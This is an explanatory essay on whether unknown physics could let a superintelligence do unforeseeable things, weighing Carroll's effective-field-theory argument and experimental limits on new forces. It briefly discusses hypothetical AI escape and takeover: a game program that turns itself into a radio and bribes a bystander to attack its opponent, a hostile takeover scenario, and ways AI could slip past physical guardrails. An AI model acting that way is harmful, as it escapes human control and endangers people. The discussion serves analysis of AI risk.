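# Whether undiscovered physics could give a superintelligence unforeseeable capabilities

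## What it would mean for a superintelligence to use unknown physics

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and engineering. No such system exists, and writers on AI risk disagree about how well anyone could predict what one would do. Part of the disagreement concerns physics. Some writers argue that a superintelligence might discover laws of nature that no human knows and use them, so nobody could foresee the danger or prepare for it. Others reply that physicists already know the laws that govern matter at everyday energies, and that a machine has to work within those laws however intelligent it is.

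The argument for unforeseeable powers often starts from a thought experiment in which someone from the tenth century is asked how people a thousand years later might keep a house cool. This person understands the problem and has sensible ideas, such as building somewhere colder or running water from a stream through the living room, but does not think of an air conditioner. Even with a complete blueprint of one, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

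The observer lacks a handful of facts. An air conditioner circulates a fluid that boils at a low temperature. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors. The vapour then runs through a coil outside the house, where it gives up heat and condenses. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a stretch of pipe at low pressure, where it boils and takes heat out of the room. Someone who does not know how pressure and temperature are related would see only a closed loop of pipe. They also could not tell from the drawing why electricity would turn the compressor.

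An agent is strongly uncontainable, relative to some observer, if it can use strategies that the observer would not recognise as workable even after seeing them in full. The air conditioner is an example for a tenth-century observer, who could not tell from the blueprint that it would work. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a reference site for which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, uses the same example with an eleventh-century observer and compares it with a milder kind of unpredictability. Nobody could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, without playing chess at least as well. But a spectator knew the rules it played by, and a strong player could usually work out afterwards what a move was for.

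The relation also depends on the domain. At tic-tac-toe, a perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the person can play perfectly too. But Arbital points out that the computer is part of the real world, and a clever enough program might switch its transistors to send radio signals, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Radio, the internet and bribery are all familiar and require no unknown physical law. The opponent fails to foresee the punch because they thought the domain was smaller than it was.

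### The argument from past ignorance

People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had much the same brains. Earlier generations were wrong whenever they thought their picture of nature was the true one, which gives us an inductive reason to doubt that ours is the first to know the real laws. If our picture is also wrong, a machine more intelligent than us may be able to do things that we cannot foresee, just as the tenth century could not foresee the twentieth.

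The physicist Sean Carroll is the usual target of criticism because he claims that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, replies that leading thinkers could have said the same at many times in history, since the ancient Greeks probably believed it of their own physics, as did physicists after Newton. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) makes a similar argument about a chimpanzee who feels safe from humans at the top of a tree because he could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. If told that some way of reaching him was physically impossible, he would agree.

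In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, Carroll (2010) already concedes much of this. He writes that physicists are infamous for announcing that they have nearly figured everything out, only to run into a revolutionary discovery, and that he has no idea how close anyone is to a complete theory. His claim covers only the phenomena people meet without telescopes or particle accelerators, because an unknown force strong enough to matter there would already have shown up in experiments. The Greeks had no such evidence. So the historical objection requires an example of an earlier claim that failed despite having the same narrow scope and similar evidence, not just a count of how often people have been overconfident.

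Earlier ages were missing laws of physics, which is some reason to think we are too. Hardly any physicist would deny it, since nobody knows what dark matter consists of or what happens at the centre of a black hole. But concluding that a superintelligence would have unforeseeable powers requires two more premises. The missing laws must affect ordinary matter at energies a machine on Earth could reach, and a clever enough reasoner must be able to find them. Nuclear energy is the best historical evidence for the first premise. The second needs separate support, because physics advanced between the tenth century and the twentieth through a thousand years of experiment as well as thought.

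### Domains known well enough to bound any agent

The opposing argument is that we understand some parts of nature so well that no agent, however intelligent, can surprise us there. The usual example is that no chemical reagent can turn lead into gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so turning lead into gold means removing protons. Chemical reagents act on the electrons around the nucleus, with energies of a few electronvolts (eV) per atom, while pulling one proton out of a lead nucleus takes about eight million eV. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt.

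No chemical procedure can turn lead into gold if the reagents are not radioactive. This holds even for substances no chemist has imagined and procedures no chemist could follow. Such a limit deserves to be called a bound because it applies to every possible design, so people can state it without knowing the design. It does not cover particle accelerators, which physicists have used to make gold from lead in amounts far too small to see. An agent could therefore make gold from lead, but only by using nuclear energies, and people know what equipment for that looks like.

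Similar limits apply to much of engineering. Every machine needs a source of energy, and no heat engine can exceed the efficiency limit that Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824. If an undiscovered law allowed faster-than-light travel to places the traveller had never visited, the absence of alien visitors would be harder to explain than it already is. This is only weak evidence against such a law, because it counts for nothing if there are no aliens.

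Chess gives some idea of what superhuman skill looks like when everyone knows the rules. AlphaZero, the program DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself without any human games and beat the strongest program of the day. Yet it settled on many openings that humans had played for centuries, and experts could follow most of its moves. Superhuman skill may not be as easy to follow in richer domains. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for superhuman play, chess leaves some, and the physical world offers far more possibilities than chess.

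The dispute matters in practice because some plans for controlling advanced AI depend on having the physics right. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark (2023) proposes that AI systems should have to prove that the actions they recommend stay inside precisely defined guardrails, and he holds that people can model physical, digital and social systems exactly enough to define them. But Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised, because real computers are physical objects and the best human understanding of physical law seems to change radically from time to time.

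Goertzel is right that such a proof is only as good as its premises, but a revolution in fundamental physics is probably not the most likely way for them to fail. People would write the guardrails for a data centre in terms of rooms, cables and chips, not quarks. The tic-tac-toe machine that turns itself into a radio would get past guardrails like these without using any unknown physics.

### Three things "unknown physics" can mean

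Much of the disagreement comes from using "unknown physics" to mean three different things. One is a new fundamental law, a rule for the basic particles and forces that does not follow from other known rules, such as a law governing an undiscovered force.

Unknown physics can also mean a phenomenon that the known laws permit but that nobody predicted. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons and atomic nuclei since the 1920s, but someone who had never seen ice could hardly use it to work out the many crystal forms that water takes under pressure. Nobody doubts the equation, but too many particles act on one another for anyone to solve it directly, a difficulty physicists call the many-body problem. In practice, they find out how water behaves under pressure by compressing it in experiments.

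Using unknown physics can also mean using a design that nobody foresaw, although every phenomenon in it is familiar. A chimpanzee knows that wood holds weight and that a branch can lean against a trunk, but he still does not foresee a ladder. Feats of skill can be just as hard to foresee. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* grants that no intelligence can override the fundamental laws, but cites Trevor Rainbolt, an ordinary human being who correctly identified Indonesia as the location of a photograph showing only blue sky, which most people would have called impossible.

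The air conditioner's electric motor does not make it an example of a new law. The motor runs on electromagnetism, one of the fundamental forces, and no one in the tenth century had its equations, but anything that turns a shaft can drive a compressor. In 1851 John Gorrie, a Florida doctor who wanted to cool his patients' rooms, patented a machine that made ice by compressing air, cooling it and letting it expand again. He had no electric motor, and James Clerk Maxwell had not yet written down the equations of electromagnetism.

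An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands. This is not a fundamental law either, but a result of the motion of many molecules, and people can learn it by handling pumps without knowing that molecules exist. Judged against today's laws, then, the air conditioner combines an unknown phenomenon with an unforeseen design.

For the observer in the thought experiment, it makes no difference whether the missing knowledge is a fundamental law or some other fact about how matter behaves. People in the tenth century understood neither electromagnetism nor the behaviour of gases, and lacking either one would have made the blueprint look just as useless. Strong uncontainability requires facts that the observer lacks, but those facts need not be fundamental laws. Carroll could be entirely right about the everyday world and a superintelligence could still be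 strongly uncontainable in it, because it might know what some material does under conditions nobody has tried.

The tenth-century observer had no tested equations for matter, so he could not set limits on what a device he didn't understand might do. A modern observer who doesn't understand a blueprint can still say that the device will not create energy or turn lead into gold by chemistry.

### The energy scale

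Energy per particle, rather than total energy, best separates a new fundamental law from the other kinds of surprise. An airliner at cruising speed carries an enormous amount of energy, but its motion gives each of its protons and neutrons only about three ten-thousandths of an electronvolt, so the flight doesn't test the laws of particle physics. To learn whether those laws change at higher energies, physicists have to concentrate energy on single particles.

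As an example of the energies in chemistry, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms at about half an attojoule, or roughly 3 eV. For nuclear reactions, Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a sceptical talk, gives 17.7 million eV as the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei fuse.

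| Process | Energy per particle or reaction | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal motion at room temperature | about 0.025 eV | Molecules jostle one another and stay intact |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | about 3 eV | Atoms change partners; each element stays what it was |
| Fusion of two nitrogen nuclei | 17.7 million eV | Elements turn into other elements |
| Proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider | about 13 trillion eV | Heavy particles appear and decay almost at once |

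The steps are very uneven. A chemical bond holds around a hundred times the energy of room-temperature motion, which is why furniture doesn't fall apart on its own. A nuclear reaction involves several million times the energy of a chemical bond, and a particle collider reaches several hundred thousand times the energy of a nuclear reaction. Carroll takes the known laws to hold up to about a hundred billion electronvolts per particle, far above the everyday regime, the range of conditions people normally encounter. By his estimate, the known laws now cover nuclear reactions, even though these fall outside the everyday regime.

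An undiscovered particle or force could act even at ordinary energies and remain unknown because it is weakly coupled, meaning that it interacts so little with ordinary matter that its effects are hard to detect. That same weakness would make it hard for a superintelligence to build anything with it.

### How far Yudkowsky and Soares need new law

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly do not rely on undiscovered physics, although they argue that a superintelligence would very probably defeat humanity, and the air conditioner example comes from the same body of writing. The website's page *We'd Lose* lists the topics for their sixth chapter, including the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Elsewhere on the site, they accept those laws and argue about how much is still possible within them.

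The ninth chapter of the book depicts a superintelligence that pushes its technology as far as physics allows. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the ending as an "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". It says that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. The imagined technologies include synthetic versions of the ribosome, the protein factory in living cells; drones smaller than insects that carry botulinum toxin; quantum computers; machinery that draws hydrogen out of stars and fuses it; computers that run on the output of a whole star; and self-replicating industry that boils the oceans as coolant. Some of these are wild, but none requires a force or particle unknown to physicists, and the limits they approach were calculated from known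 laws.

Their argument for fast minds works the same way. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor operations for each neural spike, existing hardware would still let it think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as a lower bound on what is physically possible. The estimate gives little indication of how soon anyone could build such a mind, or how much slow laboratory work would reduce its speed advantage.

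For technology in general, they compare their position to that of a scientist in 1850, who would have found it very hard to guess the inventions of the next hundred years. The scientist would not have been helpless, since people have worked out some inventions, most notably computers, long before anyone could build them. They say history suggests that if the known laws of physics permit a feat, there is often some way to achieve it. Because this inference covers only feats that known physics permits, it supports expecting unforeseen designs and, at most, unpredicted phenomena, but not new laws. They think a superintelligence would probably develop molecular machines, which also require no new law. They add that even this guess is not critical to the book, whose takeover scenario does not assume a general ability to build things atom by atom.

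So their case needs no new fundamental law. It does require that known laws allow many powerful designs that no one has built, and that a superintelligence could find and test them quickly. They expect the period of experiment to be fairly short because they regard such engineering as mostly a problem of thought. A sceptic could agree with them about all the physics and still dispute that. They also allow that a superintelligence might find something faster and more efficient than molecular machines. That could involve undiscovered physics, but their argument does not depend on it.

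### Three questions for any case

The air conditioner is an invented encounter between centuries. Real cases are better evidence, and there are plenty, from nuclear weapons and superconductors to circuits that came out of automated search. Three questions sort them:

1. Did it need a new fundamental law?
2. At what energy per particle did it work?
3. Could people at the time have bounded the outcome, even if they could not foresee the design?

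The question about bounds matters most to anyone who wants to prepare. The harm from a wholly unexpected device can still fall within a limit that someone had already calculated, but a device that uses only known laws can make a forecast wrong if the forecasters left out a familiar process.

For the air conditioner, these questions have fairly clear answers. It relies on no fundamental laws beyond those that hold its pipes together. It works at energies of a few tenths of an electronvolt or less, roughly what a molecule of the fluid needs to escape from the liquid. A physicist of the 1850s could have used Carnot's result to limit its possible performance without seeing a blueprint, though people in the tenth century could not have. If a room is at 22 °C and the air outside is at 35 °C, no machine can move more than about 23 joules of heat out of the room for each joule of work.

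Even that bound applies only if the heat goes into the warm air outside. The tenth-century observer's proposal to run a cold stream through the living room would have cooled the room with hardly any work, less than the bound requires.

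## A new force or particle acting on ordinary matter

Suppose a superintelligence found a force that no physicist has detected, and built a machine that used it to stop a person's heart or corrupt a computer's memory from the next room. Walls and metal screens might offer no protection, because people choose them to block known forces. Doctors and engineers would have no idea what caused the damage. Whether such a weapon is possible depends on which new forces on ordinary matter past experiments have not ruled out.

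Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that they have left almost none. The paper is a technical defence of his 2010 claim about everyday life, and it has six steps:

1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory, a theory of fields that is accurate below a stated energy whatever happens above it.
2. One such theory, the Core Theory, agrees with all the experimental data within the everyday regime.
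3. There are only two ways to modify a theory of this kind. The known fields might behave differently, or there might be additional fields.
4. A change in the known fields large enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of such theories, and experiments also limit it.
5. Experiments show that any additional field must be too massive, too weakly coupled or too rare to affect everyday life.
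6. So there is good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

In a quantum field theory, the basic objects are fields that fill all of space, and particles are small packets of vibration in them. An electron is a packet in the electron field, and two electrons repel each other by exchanging packets of the electromagnetic field, called photons. A new force would mean a new field with its own particles.

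The physicist Frank Wilczek coined the name Core Theory for the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), he expects physicists to add to the theory but keep its core, because they have tested its equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering require. Carroll's version of the theory includes gravity only where it is weak, which leaves out black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars. Apart from nuclear reactions, it can describe everyday objects using only electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nuclei, interacting through electromagnetism and gravity.

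### Why an effective field theory states its own limits

People use effective theories all the time without calling them that. Students rolling a ball down a ramp, for example, can ignore both the atoms in the ball and the expansion of the universe (Koren 2020, *The Hierarchy Problem*). With an atomic clock and a scanning tunnelling microscope they would begin to see small errors, which they could correct in order of size. An effective field theory makes this systematic by specifying the fields that matter, the symmetries they obey and a rule for ranking the corrections. In particle physics, corrections are usually ranked by the ratio E/Λ, where E is the energy of the particles and Λ, the cutoff, is the energy above which physicists expect to need a different theory.

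Events above the cutoff influence events below it, because quantum theory allows heavy particles to appear briefly as "virtual" particles even when there is too little energy to make real ones. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson showed how to absorb all these influences into an infinite series of interactions among the light fields. A few of these interactions dominate at low energies. The rest are divided by powers of Λ, so they fade as the energy drops.

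Newton's law of gravity came with no such series. Astronomers could check it against the planets, but they could not tell from the law where it would fail. It might have failed for very strong or very weak gravity, at high speeds, for antimatter, or for objects rotating in a particular direction. It fails where gravity is strong, and Mercury's orbit deviates slightly from its predictions as a result, but physicists had to discover this by observation. Carroll can answer the objection from Computational Complexity that physicists after Newton would have made the same claim by pointing out that those physicists had no theory of where their law would stop working.

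The errors of an effective field theory depend on the energies and momenta of the interacting particles. The theory doesn't determine the energy at which these errors become large, so physicists have to find it by experiment. But because the errors depend on energy and momentum, physicists who have tested the theory up to some energy can trust it at lower energies, even in circumstances nobody has tried.

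Step 1 needs its own support because nature might not follow a quantum field theory at all. Carroll cites an argument by Steven Weinberg that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, contains particles, and does not let distant experiments affect each other. The deepest theory could then involve strings, or a space made of separate points, without affecting chemistry. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. The argument also does not cover very strong fields, such as those of black holes.

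### How small the corrections are

Carroll sets the cutoff at a hundred billion electronvolts (10¹¹ eV), the energy up to which he trusts the known laws. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have about a hundred times that energy in total, but the quarks and gluons inside the protons share it, so he takes 10¹¹ eV as a reasonable figure for the energy of single-particle collisions that physicists have thoroughly explored.

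The everyday regime lies well below this cutoff. Pulling the electron out of a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV, and fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV. To include the reactions that power the Sun and leave a margin, Carroll extends the everyday regime to 10⁹ eV, still a hundred times below the cutoff.

A typical correction to the behaviour of the known fields has a relative size of about c(E/Λ)², where physicists expect c to be somewhere near 1. For a chemical process at 1 eV, the correction is (1/10¹¹)², or 10⁻²². It is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for deuterium–tritium fusion and 10⁻⁴ at the upper edge of the everyday regime. Changing chemistry by one per cent would require c to be about 10²⁰.

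The weak nuclear force shows how such a correction behaves. Its carriers, the W and Z bosons, have masses just below 10¹¹ eV, so at low energies it acts like one of these suppressed interactions and contributes almost nothing to chemistry. But it is the only known force that can turn a neutron into a proton, and caesium-137 is dangerous because its nuclei decay in this way. Suppression makes the decay slow but does not prevent it, so a suppressed interaction can still do harm when no stronger force can cause the same change and the energy is already stored in the nucleus.

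The expectation that c is near 1, which physicists call naturalness, already conflicts with the mass of the Higgs boson, which is far smaller than naturalness suggests if the Core Theory remains valid up to much higher energies. Many physicists expected the LHC to find new particles that would explain this, but it has not. Koren suggests that gravity may force effective field theory to break down in a way that explains the failure of naturalness. Carroll himself says that philosophers should examine naturalness more closely.

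This weakens step 4 somewhat but does not help the imagined weapon much. The Higgs mass is smaller than expected, whereas the weapon would need a correction about twenty powers of ten larger than expected at chemical energies. Atomic measurements are accurate enough that they would have revealed such a correction long ago.

### New particles

Adding a field is the other way to change the Core Theory. To affect people or machines, an unknown particle would have to interact with electrons, protons or neutrons far more strongly than neutrinos do. About ten trillion neutrinos pass through each square centimetre near the Earth every second, yet Carroll estimates that only about one interacts with an atom in a person's body over a lifetime.

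Physicists can look for such particles by trying to make them, because of a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose a new particle X can push on an electron by exchanging a carrier particle Y with it. Crossing symmetry lets physicists turn the diagram of this process on its side and read any particle travelling backwards in time as its antiparticle. The turned diagram shows an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, annihilating into a Y, which then decays into an X and an anti-X. The probabilities of the two processes are related, so any X that can push on electrons must sometimes appear when electrons and positrons collide.

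X would leave no track in the detector, but physicists could still notice that something was missing. In the 1990s the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) at CERN made short-lived Z bosons. Each additional kind of particle that the Z can decay into shortens its life, and by the uncertainty principle a shorter life means a wider spread in its measured energy. LEP physicists used that spread to calculate the number of kinds of neutrino, and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082. The Core Theory has three. A fourth kind with the same interactions would have raised the result to about four, a change of more than a hundred times the uncertainty.

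Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, half the mass of the Z boson, interacts with known matter as strongly as a neutrino does. The evidence is most direct for particles that the Z can decay into. A particle that interacted only through its own force carrier would affect Z decays less, so physicists also search for such particles in collisions where some of the energy is missing.

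Particles heavier than about 10¹¹ eV may be beyond the reach of present accelerators. If such particles were drifting through the Solar System, their total mass could not exceed that of the dark matter there. That allows about three particles of 10¹¹ eV in each litre of space, while a litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules. Particles this rare could not noticeably affect ordinary matter unless each one could set off the same reaction again and again, like a catalyst.

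### A fifth force

A force can also escape notice because its individual carriers interact too weakly for anyone to detect. Nobody has detected a graviton, the particle that should carry gravity, for example, but the combined pull of all the matter in the Earth keeps people on the ground. Physicists call any similar force beyond the four known ones a fifth force.

The range of a fifth force depends on the mass of its carrier. A carrier of 0.2 eV gives a range of about one micrometre, and a carrier a thousand times lighter reaches a thousand times further. Experimenters usually describe the possibilities by adding a term to the energy that Newton's law gives for two masses:

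V(r) = −(G m₁ m₂ / r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ))

Here r is the distance between the masses, λ is the range of the new force, and α is its strength compared with gravity. Beyond λ, the new term decays exponentially.

The best instrument for detecting a new force at distances between a micrometre and a metre is the torsion balance, which Henry Cavendish used in 1798 to measure the strength of gravity. Experimenters hang a bar or disc from a thin fibre, bring another mass near it and measure how far the fibre twists. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reviews the past decade of progress. A group at the University of Washington has measured the force across a gap of 52 micrometres, about the width of a fine hair. At separations of centimetres, a group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China has shown that any new force must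 be less than a ten-thousandth as strong as gravity.

Carroll's limits, taken from a 2009 review, already require any new force with a range of more than 0.1 mm to be weaker than gravity, and any with a range of a millimetre or more to be less than a thousandth as strong. A weapon that worked from the next room would need a range of metres. The gravitational pull of a one-tonne machine on someone a metre away is less than a hundred-millionth of the Earth's, and a new force could add at most a thousandth of that.

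The limits are looser at shorter distances, because electrical disturbances swamp the tiny forces between small objects. At a range of one micrometre, a new force could be 10⁹ times as strong as gravity. But the gravitational pull between two protons is about 10⁻³⁶ times the electrical force between them, so this new force would still be only about 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

A force with this range and strength would produce a pressure of 2πGαρ²λ² between two thick metal plates that touch each other, where ρ is the density of each plate. For a density of ten tonnes per cubic metre, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ pascals. Air pressure is more than two billion times greater. Moving the plates a tenth of a millimetre apart would reduce the force to practically nothing because of the factor e^(−r/λ).

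For new forces with a range below a micrometre, neutron stars now give stronger evidence than laboratories do. A neutron star is the dense remnant of an exploded star, and its matter would emit any low-mass particle that interacts with protons and neutrons. These particles would carry energy away, so the star would cool faster. *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues, 2025) simulated the cooling of five old neutron stars and compared the results with their measured ages and brightness. Old, cold stars emit few neutrinos, which makes an extra loss of energy easier to see.

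They found no sign of one. Their limit on its strength is about 4 × 10¹⁰ times gravity for ranges from about two nanometres to a micrometre. The limit is looser at shorter ranges but is still the strictest available almost down to a picometre. Carroll's figures had allowed a force of up to a millionth of the strength of electromagnetism at the width of an atom, and the stellar limit rules out most of what they allowed. The calculation depends on how nuclear matter behaves at enormous densities, so the limit on the particle's coupling is uncertain by a factor of two or three. It also assumes that the particle is equally light everywhere. Some theorists have proposed particles that become heavy inside dense matter, and stars would emit few of those.

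| Range of the new force | Source of the limit | Greatest strength compared with gravity | Compared with the electrical force between protons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centimetres | Torsion balances (Murata and colleagues) | 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.1 mm | Torsion balances (Carroll) | 1 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 1 micrometre | Laboratory tests (Carroll) | 10⁹ | about 10⁻²⁷ |
| 2 nanometres to 1 micrometre | Neutron stars (Fiorillo and colleagues) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |

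Many of the short-range experiments were also meant to test whether space has extra dimensions too small to see. If it did, gravity would grow much faster than Newton's law predicts once two objects came closer than the size of those dimensions. For two extra dimensions, Murata and colleagues find that collider data now limit the distance at which this begins to about 4 micrometres, down from 23 a decade ago. At that limit, gravity between two protons an atom's width apart would be more than a billion times stronger than Newton's law predicts, but still only about 10⁻²⁷ of the electrical force between them.

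### The muon and X17

Two recent measurements seemed to point to unknown particles. One was of the magnetic strength of the muon, a short-lived relative of the electron that is about 200 times heavier. Virtual particles slightly change this strength, and undiscovered particles would too. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory differed from the prediction by more than three standard deviations. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) reports that Fermilab then confirmed the measurement and the gap grew to 4.2 standard deviations.

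The problem turned out to lie mostly in the prediction. Its hardest part is the effect of virtual quarks and gluons, called hadronic vacuum polarisation. The standard estimate of 2020 derived this effect from measured collisions of electrons and positrons. According to *Compatibility of the Updated $(g-2)_\mu$, $(g-2)_e$ and PADME-Favored Couplings* (2026), Fermilab's final average exceeds that estimate by (262 ± 45) × 10⁻¹¹, or nearly six standard deviations. But according to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), theorists have since learned to calculate the effect from the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time, a method known as lattice QCD. The latest such prediction in the BMW/DMZ paper differs from the measurement by only 0.5 standard deviations.

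*Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) concludes that there is now "nothing missing" between theory and experiment. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), from the Fermilab experiment, also finds full agreement, but cautions that the lattice calculations still disagree with the estimates from electron–positron data, and that physicists need to understand why before the comparison is firm. The experiment is 4.3 times more precise than the theory, so the theoretical uncertainty could hide a small effect of unknown particles. Even if the old discrepancy had been real, it would have changed the muon's magnetism by less than three parts in a billion.

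The other claim came from ATOMKI, a nuclear research institute in Hungary. In 2016 physicists there reported that excited beryllium nuclei emitted more electron–positron pairs at certain angles than expected, and suggested that an unknown particle with a mass of about 17 million eV, now called X17, was decaying into these pairs. In 2024 the MEG II experiment in Switzerland looked for the particle and found no significant sign of it. Physicists were still studying the claim in January 2026, when the *Compatibility* paper compared the ATOMKI results with the interaction strengths favoured by PADME, an Italian experiment that has also searched for X17.

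X17 would be a more awkward discovery for Carroll than a new particle at the LHC, because its mass is well inside his everyday regime. It would show that physicists can overlook a particle that ordinary nuclei emit. But it would not contradict step 5, which allows undiscovered light particles if they interact weakly. It would also be of little use as a weapon. A force carried by a particle of 17 million eV has a range of about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, roughly the width of a large nucleus, which is too short to reach from one atom to the next.

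### Ways the argument could fail

Carroll's whole case assumes that forces are local, meaning that the field around an object is the sum of the fields of its individual particles. He acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong. A non-local force might depend on how the particles are arranged as a whole, so a human brain could produce a force that the same particles would not produce if arranged as a cantaloupe. Carroll knows of no careful study of this possibility and sees little motivation for one.

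This would be the most useful of his loopholes to a superintelligence, which could build arrangements of matter that have never existed. No finite set of experiments can rule out such a force in every arrangement. But people have made an enormous variety of crystals, alloys, drugs and computer chips, and explaining them has never required such a force. A machine searching for the right arrangement would have no theory to guide it.

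Another loophole involves quantum measurement. Standard quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and which one occurs is random. If something hidden steered the outcomes, an agent that controlled it might be able to influence chance events such as the decay of an atom. Theorists have studied such ideas mainly to explain consciousness. Physicists have compared huge numbers of outcomes in collider experiments with the predicted probabilities and found no support for these ideas.

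Finally, the world might not be entirely physical, and Carroll says that in that case "all bets are off". Nobody has explained how something non-physical would move matter, or how a machine could use it.

Most people who want one of these exceptions want it for the mind. Page (2020) writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He is right that physicists do not run precision tests of particle physics inside living brains. If brains did obey special laws, they would be one place where an unknown force could act on people without showing up in a collider.

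*Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life*, a post on Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe, answers the objection that brains might follow different physics. Electrons obey the same equations in a rock and in a human heart, and the complexity of brains is no evidence that their atoms follow different rules. Carroll compares the known laws to the rules of chess, which someone can know without being a grandmaster. To change his mind, a critic would have to point to something a brain does that conflicts with the known laws. That demand is reasonable because special brain physics has no independent support.

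Philosophers have raised more general doubts. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions why people believe that small things determine the behaviour of large ones. It suggests that they learned this from everyday objects, such as cloth made of threads, and then extended it to scales where their intuitions may fail. To predict how devices behave, Carroll needs the principle only for atoms and their parts, where chemistry and nuclear physics have tested it heavily, and not at the far smaller scales where quantum gravity would matter.

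Schneider (2024), in *Spacetime emergence*, questions the idea of a "regime". When physicists derive a simpler low-energy theory from a known complete theory, it is clear what the low-energy regime is a part of. But they built the Core Theory without knowing the complete theory, which raises the question "regimes of what?" Schneider also points out that people often define the familiar regime by the behaviour they have already documented. Claiming that a theory works in that regime then comes close to saying that things behave as we have seen them behave.

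Carroll defines the everyday regime, where the Core Theory applies, by energy per particle rather than by the phenomena people have seen, so anyone can calculate whether a machine nobody has built would fall within it. Schneider's target is general relativity and the origin of spacetime, and he does not dispute the predictions of particle physics at low energies. His question is still fair for step 1, though, because Carroll's interpretation of the cutoff holds only if the unknown theory at energies above it reduces to a quantum field theory below it.

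### Explaining and exploiting

Carroll argued in 2010 that we don't need unknown fields to explain everyday life, because a force strong enough to matter there would already have shown up. This does not settle what someone could do deliberately with a weaker force, and a superintelligence might create circumstances that do not occur in everyday life.

Under Preposterous Universe's *The Effective Field Theory of Everyday Life, Revisited* (2011), a commenter called Loki wrote that the laws people need for everyday life depend on their technology. Nobody needs relativity to explain a solid table, for example, but satellite navigation does not work without it. Another reader, responding to Preposterous Universe's *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, suggested that everyday life might one day include devices that couple exotic phenomena to the fields we observe easily.

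The laser shows that an effect with little importance in everyday life can become important in a device. In 1917 Einstein worked out that light can stimulate an atom to emit more light of the same kind. This effect plays almost no part in the light of an ordinary lamp. In 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first laser from a ruby, which contains a trace of chromium. He put most of the chromium atoms into an excited state, which made the effect dominant.

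However, atoms always interacted strongly with light, and the laser supplied the right conditions. The Core Theory covers any device that assembles known particles in unusual conditions, provided the energy per particle stays below the cutoff. Such a device built in the year 3000 would obey the same equations as a table, which answers much of Loki's objection. An unknown field is different because its coupling to matter is itself tiny. A builder can add more source material, but the limits on fifth forces already apply to large lumps of matter, in which the pull of every atom adds up.

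A device might instead amplify the effect, as particle detectors in a sense already do. A reader called Travis gave the example of a physicist who drinks a beer to celebrate finding a new particle at the LHC, so that an exotic particle causes an everyday event. But the particle supplies only a signal, and the detector's electronics supply the energy to record it. Similarly, an unknown particle might trigger a device that someone had already placed near the victim. The harm would come from the device, which needs a familiar source of energy and which people could find and disarm.

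Mechanics, electromagnetism, quantum theory and nuclear physics all changed what people could build, but part of Carroll's reply about technology is that fundamental discoveries now rarely do. He thinks the last new particle or force to find a practical use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle discovered in 1947. In the 1970s doctors at Los Alamos tried treating tumours with pion beams. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to use the particles they already had, and even quantum computers rely on laws known for well over half a century.

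He gives physical reasons for this too. The particles still to be found either can only be made in accelerators costing billions and decay within zeptoseconds, or interact too weakly to manipulate. A superintelligence might be able to afford the accelerators, but the short lifetimes would still be a serious obstacle. Light travels less than a picometre in a zeptosecond, a small fraction of the width of an atom, so the particles would decay almost where the machine made them unless they moved extremely close to the speed of light.

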